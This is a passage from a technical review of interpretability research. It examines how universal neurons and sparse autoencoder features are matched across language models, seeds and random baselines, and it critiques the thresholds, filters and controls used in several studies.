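Excess correlation is also biased against neurons with high baselines, because a correlation can't exceed 1 and so a neuron's excess can't exceed 1 minus its baseline. Suppose a neuron follows a broad property of the text and has a baseline correlation of 0.6 with a random mixture. Even with a perfect match in every other model, its excess would be only 0.4, and it would fail the test. Dividing the excess by the available range, as described earlier, would give it a score of 100 per cent.

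By contrast, the score favors neurons with a rare, isolated role. If a neuron's counterpart is unrelated to the other 4,095 neurons in its layer and all have equal variance, the neuron's best correlation with 4,096 random mixtures would be at most about 0.06, so almost all of its correlation with the counterpart counts as excess. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are usually quiet and occasionally very active, whereas the inputs to other neurons are roughly normally distributed. They see this as a sign that each universal neuron represents one feature. That is plausible, but the score itself probably contributes to the difference.

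### The threshold and the neurons above it

The figure of 1 to 5 per cent depends on a cut-off of 0.5, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, show how much this matters. They computed excess correlations for five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training, and counted the neurons above three different thresholds:

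| Training steps | Share above 0.4 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the share of neurons counted as universal. In GPT-2 small, Nandan and colleagues found a share of 5.71 per cent and Gurnee and colleagues found 4.16 per cent. The figures may differ partly because Nandan and colleagues counted universal neurons separately for each pair of models, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged over the four other models first. Nandan and colleagues used only five million tokens, but that would raise the best match expected by chance to just 0.002.

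In their January 2024 preprint, Gurnee and colleagues concluded that only about 1 to 5 per cent of neurons are universal, and took this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour. In the June 2024 journal version, they changed the conclusion to say that 1 to 5 per cent "pass a certain threshold of universality", dropped the remark about the wrong unit, and added a graph of the share at every threshold. The graph is the better result because a reader who thinks that 0.3 is enough, or that 0.7 is too little, can find the corresponding share.

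Gurnee and colleagues also used the threshold to choose which neurons to study closely. They inspected many of the neurons above 0.5 by hand, wrote several hundred automatic tests based on what they saw, and used the tests to sort the neurons into families. Besides the unigram neurons, they found neurons for the previous token, for position in the text, for grammatical categories such as plurals, and for topics. They conclude that universal neurons are often interpretable.

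They don't report how many neurons below the threshold would pass the same tests. If a tenth as many did, universality would be useful for finding interpretable neurons, but if just as many did, it wouldn't help. The tests also favour the neurons that inspired them, and with several hundred tests per neuron, some will fit by chance. A fairer comparison would apply the tests to an equal number of neurons with low excess correlation from the same layers, ideally without telling the person inspecting them which group each neuron belongs to.

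The alphabet neurons are a better case because the denominator is obvious. These neurons respond most to a token that is a single letter, and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found at least one above the threshold for 18 of the 26 letters. Some letters had several, and duplicates were common among universal neurons, so the 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium must represent fewer than 1,253 distinct features. One-to-one matching would have prevented several neurons in one model from being matched to the same neuron in another.

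Some of the findings don't depend on selecting neurons that look alike. Gurnee and colleagues also examined how the output weights of every neuron in all five copies of GPT-2 medium raise or lower the probability of particular next tokens. After about the middle of the network, neurons that promote a coherent group of tokens, such as years, became steadily more common. Near the very end, neurons that suppress such groups outnumbered them. The pattern was similar across the five copies and in five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, though it doesn't show that any particular neuron recurs.

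"Entropy neurons" adjust how confident a model is in its next prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found one while looking through the neurons with the largest weights in one copy of GPT-2 medium. It ranked fifteenth, and they called most of the others "relatively uninteresting". They then found a similar pair in one copy of GPT-2 small. Their interventions on these neurons are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but two models are too few to show that it is universal.

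### Training checkpoints and ablations

Nandan and colleagues studied when universal neurons appear and whether they matter. Their three checkpoints lie a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. At the 0.5 threshold, the share of universal neurons at the first checkpoint was already more than four fifths of the share at the last, so most of the growth happened before they started measuring. A checkpoint from before training would have shown how much of the 4.74 per cent was there from the beginning.

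They also found that more than 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at a later checkpoint, and more than 90 per cent in the last two layers. This is far above the 5 or 6 per cent expected if the label were reassigned at random each time. But a network's weights change only somewhat between 100,000 and 200,000 steps, so most neurons should keep their roles whether or not another network shares them. To test whether universal neurons are unusually stable, one would have to compare them with other neurons in the same layers, for instance by correlating each neuron with itself at the earlier checkpoint.

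Nandan and colleagues tested whether universal neurons matter by ablating them (setting their outputs to zero) and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Ablating all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. Ablating all the non-universal neurons, the control, had a minimal effect. The researchers conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

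The control result is hard to believe as described. At the 0.5 threshold, about 94 per cent of the neurons are non-universal, so GPT-2 small would have to work almost normally with nearly all of its feed-forward neurons switched off. Perhaps the control group was smaller than the description implies, in which case the comparison depends on how Nandan and colleagues chose it. The first version of the paper doesn't describe matching the two groups by number, weight size or activity.

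Ablation controls need to be matched to the universal neurons because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons typically have large weights, and removing such neurons is likely to do more damage whether or not other models share them. A convincing control would pair each universal neuron with a non-universal one from the same layer with similar weights and activity levels, then ablate equal numbers of each. Until someone runs this control, the ablations show that universal neurons affect the output, but not that they matter more because they are universal.

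### The other 95 per cent

Because of superposition, two networks can learn the same features even if 95 per cent or more of their neurons have no close match. Suppose two networks learn exactly the same 2,000 features, and each stores them on 1,000 neurons, two per neuron, in random pairs. If a neuron in one network stores features 1 and 2, its closest match in the other will probably share only one of them, storing features 1 and 3, for example. If the features are independent and equally strong, the correlation between these two neurons is 0.5, which falls below the threshold once any baseline is subtracted. Only about one neuron in 2,000 stores the same pair in both networks, so neuron matching would find almost no universal neurons even though the networks share every feature.

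Gurnee and colleagues apply the same reasoning in reverse, arguing that a neuron that recurs probably represents a single feature because a random combination of unrelated features is very unlikely to recur. This is a good argument for looking at universal neurons first, but it also means their method can detect only shared features that have their own neuron in both networks.

Neurons can still help explain a single model even if few of them match across retrained copies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) presents evidence that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. That doesn't establish whether a retrained copy would use corresponding neurons. If the copy's features fell on different combinations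 of neurons, a researcher would have to separate the features before comparing them.

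## Matching sparse autoencoder features, and how much they vary between runs

Researchers usually separate features that share neurons with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is on a given input, and its decoder stores a direction for each entry. Each entry therefore has two properties that a researcher can compare with an entry in another dictionary: the inputs on which it is active, and its direction. (Strictly speaking, the entries are "latents", which may or may not correspond to features that the model uses, but most papers call them features.)

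### Activations and directions

One can compare features' activations by running both models on the same text and correlating each feature in one dictionary with each feature in the other. This works for any two models that divide text into the same tokens. One can also compare features' directions by taking their cosine, but this makes sense only if both dictionaries describe the same space. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model share a space, but two trained on different models don't.

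A raw cosine between features of different models is meaningless because each model has its own coordinate system. Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, two small language models from the same family, have 512 and 768 coordinates, so the cosine between their features isn't defined. If two models have the same number of coordinates, one can compute the cosine, but it will typically be about zero for the two models' French features, as it will for two unrelated features. A low cosine is therefore not evidence against universality.

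Even within one model, comparing features by activation and by direction can lead to opposite conclusions about whether they match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have the same direction but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but exactly proportional activations. For example, one autoencoder's feature for French legal texts and another's feature for French novels could both point in a common "French" direction. Their cosine similarity would be 1, even though they are never active on the same text.

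Features can also split. If one dictionary has a single French feature and the other divides the same activity equally among n features, the activation similarity between the single feature and each part is 1/√n. That is 0.71 for two parts and 0.5 for four, so a cut-off of 0.7 would accept the two-way split and reject the four-way split.

A third option is to remove each feature and compare the effects on the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, if the output depends linearly on the activations, the similarity between two features' effects equals the similarity between their activations multiplied by the cosine between the output changes that their directions produce. Two features that are never active together therefore have unrelated effects, even if they point the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how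 many matched pairs reach a high cosine and how many pass a test on the output.

### Similar arrangements in different models

The main positive study is by Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They don't claim that different models have identical features. Their hypothesis is that features are arranged in similar ways relative to one another, so that one model's feature space would resemble the other's after a suitable transformation. They compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, three Gemma models with one another, and two versions of Llama 3 8B, among others. In a later version of the paper, the procedure for each pair of layers is as follows:

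1. Run both models on the same web text (30,000 tokens for Pythia, 22,500 for Gemma) and pair each feature of one autoencoder with the feature of the other that it correlates with most.
2. Discard pairs in which a feature's five strongest activations include punctuation, a space or a similar token. Also discard pairs that have no word in common among their strongest activations, pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and pairs in which several features have the same partner.
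3. List the directions of the remaining features in two tables, with partners in the same row, and compute two similarity scores that don't depend on the coordinate systems.
4. Shuffle the pairing, usually 100 times, and recompute the scores.

The first score, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), reduces each table to its main dimensions, finds the combinations of dimensions that correlate best between the tables, and averages their correlations. The second is representational similarity analysis, applied here to distances between features instead of between inputs.

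The highlighted result compares layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The distance-based score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. For the Llama models, SVCCA was 0.3. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer did no better than random pairing. The gap between 0.70 and 0.009 is far too large to be explained by the choice of layers.

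The two scores support claims of different strength. SVCCA allows each space to be stretched as well as rotated, so its score of 0.70 means that one model's features predict much of the arrangement in the other after this flexible fit. Without stretching, the distances between features agree only weakly across the two models.

Lan and colleagues then repeated the comparison for groups of features that are active on words from a list, such as names of countries. These are the SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each family, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets:

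| Word group | Pythia: pairs | Pythia: score | Gemma: pairs | Gemma: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

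All of these except countries in Gemma beat the shuffled pairs at the 5 per cent level. The chance level is higher for smaller groups, so raw scores aren't comparable between groups. The calendar words are a subset of the time words, so the first two rows are partly the same result.

It is less clear that these scores depend much on meaning. In Pythia-70m, the 24 emotion features cover only 13 words, with four features each for "pain" and "free". If both models place their "pain" features close together, that alone would raise the score. Lan and colleagues suggest a better control, comparing each group with the same number of correlated pairs chosen regardless of meaning, but they hadn't run it. The 0.83 therefore shows that the 24 matched pairs line up, but not that they line up better than 24 matched pairs chosen regardless of meaning.

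### What the filters do to the denominator

Lan and colleagues report that the filters typically left about 20 per cent of the feature pairs. For the Pythia layers in the table above, the filters left 8,170 of 32,768 pairs. Lan and colleagues then removed features that shared a partner, which left 4,796 pairs (15 per cent). Across all the Pythia layer pairs they tabulate, the share ranged from 6 to 23 per cent, with a median of 12. For the Llama models it was 7 per cent.

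The similarity scores therefore describe only the 15 per cent of features that survived filtering, so a statement such as "feature spaces are similar across models" is too broad. The 15 per cent isn't a match rate, since a pair can survive with a correlation barely above 0.1. The other 85 per cent can't all be counted as failures to match, because a feature active on one token in 10,000 would be active about three times in the whole sample, which is too few to identify its partner.

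The choice of filters also depends partly on the result. Lan and colleagues removed punctuation features because doing so greatly raised the scores. They checked this on two autoencoders trained with different seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories. Filtering out full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, whereas filtering out seven random tokens left it at 0.73. The rise therefore isn't due to having fewer features, and punctuation features do line up less well. Lan and colleagues suggest that a feature active on an exclamation mark may carry information about the preceding words, so activation on the same mark is a poor guide to which features match. This is plausible, but the excluded features could also differ between models, and dropping them makes it impossible to tell.

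The random-pairing baseline doesn't correct for this, because it shuffles only the pairs that have passed the filters. It accounts for how many features remain and which ones, but not for the rule that partners must have a top word in common. Suppose one ignored the correlations and paired features at random among those with a shared top word, so that a feature for "Monday" always got a partner for "Monday". Such pairs might score well above 0.009, and the similarity, like that of the unigram neurons, might then go no further than individual words. (Lan and colleagues did find little similarity between the features of a trained Pythia-70m and those of a randomised one.)

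### Two autoencoders on one model

Lan and colleagues trained two autoencoders with different seeds on Pythia-70m to find the within-model ceiling for such comparisons. The average SVCCA on matching layers was only 0.376, compared with 0.94 for the children's story model. The ceiling therefore varies greatly with the model and the quality of the autoencoders.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted individual features instead. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160m, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. Both sets of features lie in the same space, so their cosine similarities are meaningful. They matched features one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the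 decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this criterion, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

Chance contributes almost nothing to these rates. For 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average best cosine is at most 0.16, well below the 0.7 cut-off. This cut-off is less arbitrary than the one for universal neurons, because the cosines form a high cluster and a low one, and 0.7 helps separate them. Using one-to-one rather than free matching made almost no difference.

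Many of the unshared features look meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of this feature predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1), but the feature it was matched with in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. More runs turned up some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others.

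Agreement between runs depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. The older ReLU type penalises the total size of its activations, while the newer TopK type keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU autoencoders, even at the same sparsity. Agreement fell as the dictionary grew or as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. This helps explain why earlier work was more optimistic. For example, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to two different seeds, even though the seed also changed the training text. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of features shared, but those studies used ReLU autoencoders with smaller dictionaries.

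The low rates at which features match between runs are partly due to current tools. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, and produced dictionaries that were 17.6 per cent more consistent across seeds than the average of six kinds of autoencoder.

### Which features reappear

A match rate of 30 per cent could mean that every feature has a 30 per cent chance of reappearing, or that 30 per cent of features always reappear and the rest never do. Comparing only two autoencoders can't show which is true, so Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. All were TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, and only their initial weights differed. For each feature in one autoencoder, Gerasimov and colleagues counted how many of the other 95 contained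 a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the runs, but few features were close to that average. Around half were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and just under a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. A ReLU autoencoder of similar sparsity had 81 per cent stable and only 0.3 per cent unstable features, but it reproduced 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. In other models and layers, the share of unstable features in TopK autoencoders ranged from 0.5 to 47 per cent.

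Stable and unstable features differ in how often they are active and what they respond to. Stable features were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. A typical description of a stable feature was "the phrase 'so as to'", while a typical unstable feature responded to the letters "Tor" at the start of a word. The word "phrase" occurred in 32 per cent of the descriptions of stable features and 4 per cent of those of unstable ones, while "substring" occurred in 11 and 39 per cent respectively. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for the unstable features' lower activity.

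A feature that varies between seeds can still reflect real structure in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The plane was also reproducible, but the individual features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions in two dimensions overlap so much that many other sets of directions describe the same points nearly as well, and the set an autoencoder finds depends on the seed.

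Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same thing in GPT-2. The main dimensions spanned by one autoencoder's unstable features accounted for another's unstable features almost as well as for its own. But the effective dimension of the unstable set was about 60 per cent of the full 768, and two random subspaces of that size would capture about 60 per cent of each other by chance. Comparisons using fewer dimensions are better evidence, as is a classifier that learned to identify unstable directions in one autoencoder and did about as well on another. They say this doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

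### Whether more data helps

Training on more data makes features more reproducible, but apparently not fully reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and used Paulo and Belrose's criterion to match their features to those of a reference trained on 500 million. BatchTopK is similar to TopK but applies its limit to a whole batch of tokens at once.

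| Model | Autoencoder | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

The small autoencoders in the first BatchTopK row for Gemma already worked well. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, the 5-million-token versions preserved its predictions almost as well as the reference did, with an average difference of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two dictionaries can therefore preserve a model's predictions almost equally well when only 2 per cent of their features closely match.

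Encoder-based and decoder-based matching chose the same partner for 67 per cent of these features. Some of that agreement is probably left over from initialisation, so it may not show that most features were already recognisable. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index number in both dictionaries (feature 2782 is matched with feature 2782, for instance), which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the autoencoders had started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, even the strict match rates may be higher than independent runs would give.

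Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries converge as the data grows, under conditions that include there being only one best dictionary. The features in the artificial plane violate that condition however much data is used. Consistent with this, when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off near 8 per cent.

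### Dividing by the ceiling

One can rescale match rates in the same way as similarity scores. Suppose a researcher finds matches in model B for 25 per cent of model A's features, which looks poor beside a maximum of 100 per cent. If two autoencoders on model A share only 30 per cent of their features, the ceiling-normalised match rate is 25 / 30, or 83 per cent. (The chance rate is close to zero for a strict criterion, so there is no need to subtract a baseline.)

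The 83 per cent doesn't apply equally to all features. Let pᵢ be the probability that a new autoencoder on model A finds feature i again, and let sᵢ be 1 if model B has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If an autoencoder on B finds the features that B has with the same probabilities, then

normalised rate = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ

This is the share of features that B has, with each feature weighted by its stability. If every feature has a 30 per cent chance of reappearing, B has 83 per cent of them. If instead 30 per cent always reappear and 70 per cent never do, B has 25 of the 30 stable features in every hundred. The comparison can't show how many of the other 70 B has, so the true share could be anywhere from 25 to 95 per cent.

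Real features seem to lie between these cases, but the stable ones are clearly not a random sample. They are more active, matter more to the model's predictions and more often concern phrases than strings of letters. Such features may well also be more likely to form in every model. If so, the normalised rate would be too high for the rest.

The ceiling also has to come from the same matching rule and equally good autoencoders. The 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B relies on cosines, which aren't available between models, so it can't serve as the ceiling for a study that matches features by correlation. Lan and colleagues' 0.376 is probably too low a ceiling for the SVCCA of 0.35 they report between a layer of Pythia-70m and one of Pythia-160m, because the autoencoders behind the 0.376 were trained on 100 million tokens and those behind the 0.35 on about 8 billion. Dividing 0.35 by 0.376 gives a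 normalised score of 93 per cent, which a higher ceiling would reduce.

If the match rate between two models far exceeds its ceiling, the rate between seeds on the same model, the ceiling is probably wrong. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared language models with pruned copies, in which some weights had been set to zero. Autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 1 to 4 per cent of their features, yet lightly pruned models shared 50 to 80 per cent with the originals. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as confirmation that the effects of pruning they measured were real. But a model can hardly resemble its pruned copy 20 times more than it resembles itself. They used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between models, so the autoencoders on both sides probably had the same initial weights, while those used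 for the ceiling did not.

Shared initial weights might also explain their most surprising result, that rare features survived pruning much better than common ones. A rarely active feature receives few updates in training, so its direction may stay close to where it started. Two autoencoders with the same initial weights would then end up with similar directions for it. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the initial weights, rare features were less stable than common ones.

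The same problem can affect public autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection, had started from the same seed. They suspect this contributed to an earlier study's success in matching features between neighbouring layers. For a fair comparison, the autoencoders need different seeds, whether they are trained on different models or on the same one.

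## Untrained networks and input-only controls

Two language models may agree simply because they process the same text, just as two autoencoders may agree because they started from the same random weights. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network with the same text shows how much of the result exists before any learning.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in the Transformer Circuits Thread, shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer language model, which keeps the individual weights but destroys their arrangement. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting model's activations. Many of its features were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary pieces of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them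 in a way that made much sense. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the tokens alone provide.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a much larger test, with less reassuring results. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

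- **Trained:** the original model.
- **Re-randomised, including embeddings:** random numbers replace every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- **Re-randomised, excluding embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained word embeddings and the matrix that turns its final activations into predictions.
- **Step 0:** the model's actual weights before its training began.
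- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with a new random embedding for every occurrence of a token, so that "the" never looks the same twice.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, used example texts to describe each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. It then read texts with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marked tokens were the ones on which the feature was active. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test, and perfect judgement scores 1.

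For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of the random versions about as well as those of the trained one. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower on interpretability, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. It is unclear whether network size narrowed the gap, because the dictionaries grew with the models, and larger dictionaries tend to have more specific features, which are easier to describe.

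Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not evidence that a network learned the features in question, though they don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They didn't match features between networks, so the study doesn't measure universality in random models. It does undermine one common argument for universality, because showing that matched features are interpretable doesn't show that either network had to learn them.

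The random versions did differ from the trained one in what their features responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the measure is the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 0 for a feature active on only one token and 3 for a feature equally active on eight. Entropy rose from early to late layers in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth.

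Heap and colleagues offer this entropy as a rough measure of how abstract a feature is, but it isn't enough on its own, because a feature that is active on random tokens is as spread out as one for sarcasm. The noise control had consistently high entropy, although nobody could describe its features. Entropy is more informative when combined with ease of description, since only the trained models had features that were both easy to describe and, in later layers, spread over many tokens.

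### How sparse structure survives random weights

It may seem odd that a random network has describable features at all. Heap and colleagues suggest that the features are already in the input and that random weights fail to destroy them. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists how active each one is. Most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

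Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an autoencoder trained on the output can find features that are active on the same inputs as before. A second random network would have different directions but the same z. Features in the two networks could therefore match almost perfectly by activation even if neither network had learned anything.

Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, so the argument is only approximate for them. In a small simulation, Heap and colleagues passed three sparse features, squeezed into two dimensions, through a random two-layer network. The features stood out slightly more clearly in the output than in the input. In another simulation, they used unstructured noise as input, and the output was nearly as easy to reconstruct from a few active entries as the output for structured input. Random networks may therefore create sparse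 structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

Whether structure in an untrained network comes from the input or from the random weights matters for universality. Every network that receives the same input can preserve its structure, so features preserved from the input should match across seeds. There is no reason to expect structure that comes from one particular set of random weights to reappear with another set.

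The equation also shows why a comparison of directions can miss similarities that a comparison of activations would find. Lan and colleagues found little similarity between the features of a trained Pythia-70m and a randomised one, using scores that measure how directions are arranged relative to one another. If the randomised model had random word embeddings, its directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday" would be no closer than those for any other two words. The result is good evidence that the arrangement of the features depends on training, but it doesn't show that the individual features do.

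An untrained network's score also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues point out that in earlier work on chess, autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Text is already divided into rare, meaningful units, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork spans several squares.

### Random directions in the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised the dictionary instead. They first tested whether ordinary autoencoders recover features known in advance. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 of these directions. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 dictionary entries on these activations.

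When all features were active equally often, three of the four types of autoencoder reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation in the data but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8, where the best match expected by chance is at most about 0.4. TopK found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reproduced 71 per cent of the variation. TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the other three types found 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. Two dictionaries could therefore reconstruct their data well and agree on the common features while both missed most of the rest.

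For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues trained a normal autoencoder and three constrained ones. With a frozen decoder, the feature directions keep their random starting values and training changes only the encoder. With a frozen encoder, random weights largely determine when each feature is active, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. With a soft-frozen decoder, the feature directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

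They then applied standard tests. Probing picks the feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new ones, with 0.5 for guessing. Causal editing transfers feature values from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but leave other facts alone, such as that its people speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

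| Dictionary | Variation explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

A language model's descriptions of the features scored 0.88 for the soft-frozen autoencoder and 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" and that current tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders.

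The criticism is fair, but "match" is too strong. In the headline comparisons, the frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 for full training on both. No single baseline did well on every test, and picking the best of three for each test is a selection effect that makes the baselines look stronger. Across two models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three seeds per comparison.

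The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model, almost every real feature is nearly perpendicular to a given random direction. The best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of at most about 0.1, on average, with a given feature. A soft-frozen dictionary can therefore learn to come far closer to a feature than chance would allow, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that it has practically no chance of containing the feature's exact direction. Its good scores are weak evidence that random directions are enough.

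The editing score needs its own baseline. It averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. At one layer of Llama 3 8B, a frozen dictionary failed completely, explaining none of the variation and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. These close scores mostly show that the editing test barely works at that layer.

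### Whether the network or the dictionary is random

Heap and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder can find describable features in a network that has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder can do well on standard tests without learning its directions. The quality of a dictionary doesn't establish how much the network has learned, since a well-trained dictionary can faithfully describe a network that has learned nothing, and the dictionary for a network that has learned a great deal can still be poor.

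The frozen dictionaries were still partly trained. Korznikov and colleagues also tried completely random ones, but only on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They judged the features by looking at the images that activated them. Some features of the trained dictionaries showed clearer concepts, but the difference wasn't always sharp. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*) scored random directions in a trained language model's activations, with no learned encoder, and found them much less interpretable than autoencoder features. The autoencoders' advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one.

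For a universality claim, the random network is the more important control, because the hypothesis is about what networks learn. A random dictionary mainly tests the measuring instrument. However, two dictionaries can also match falsely if they start from the same random directions. Korznikov and colleagues found that a tenth of the way through training, the directions of one autoencoder typically still had a cosine of about 0.8 with their starting values. If two autoencoders began identically and then moved in unrelated ways, their matching directions would have a cosine of about 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which is close to the usual cut-off of 0.7 even with no shared learning. This adds to the suspicion that shared starting weights explain some of the high match rates between models and their pruned copies.

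### A feature for one common token

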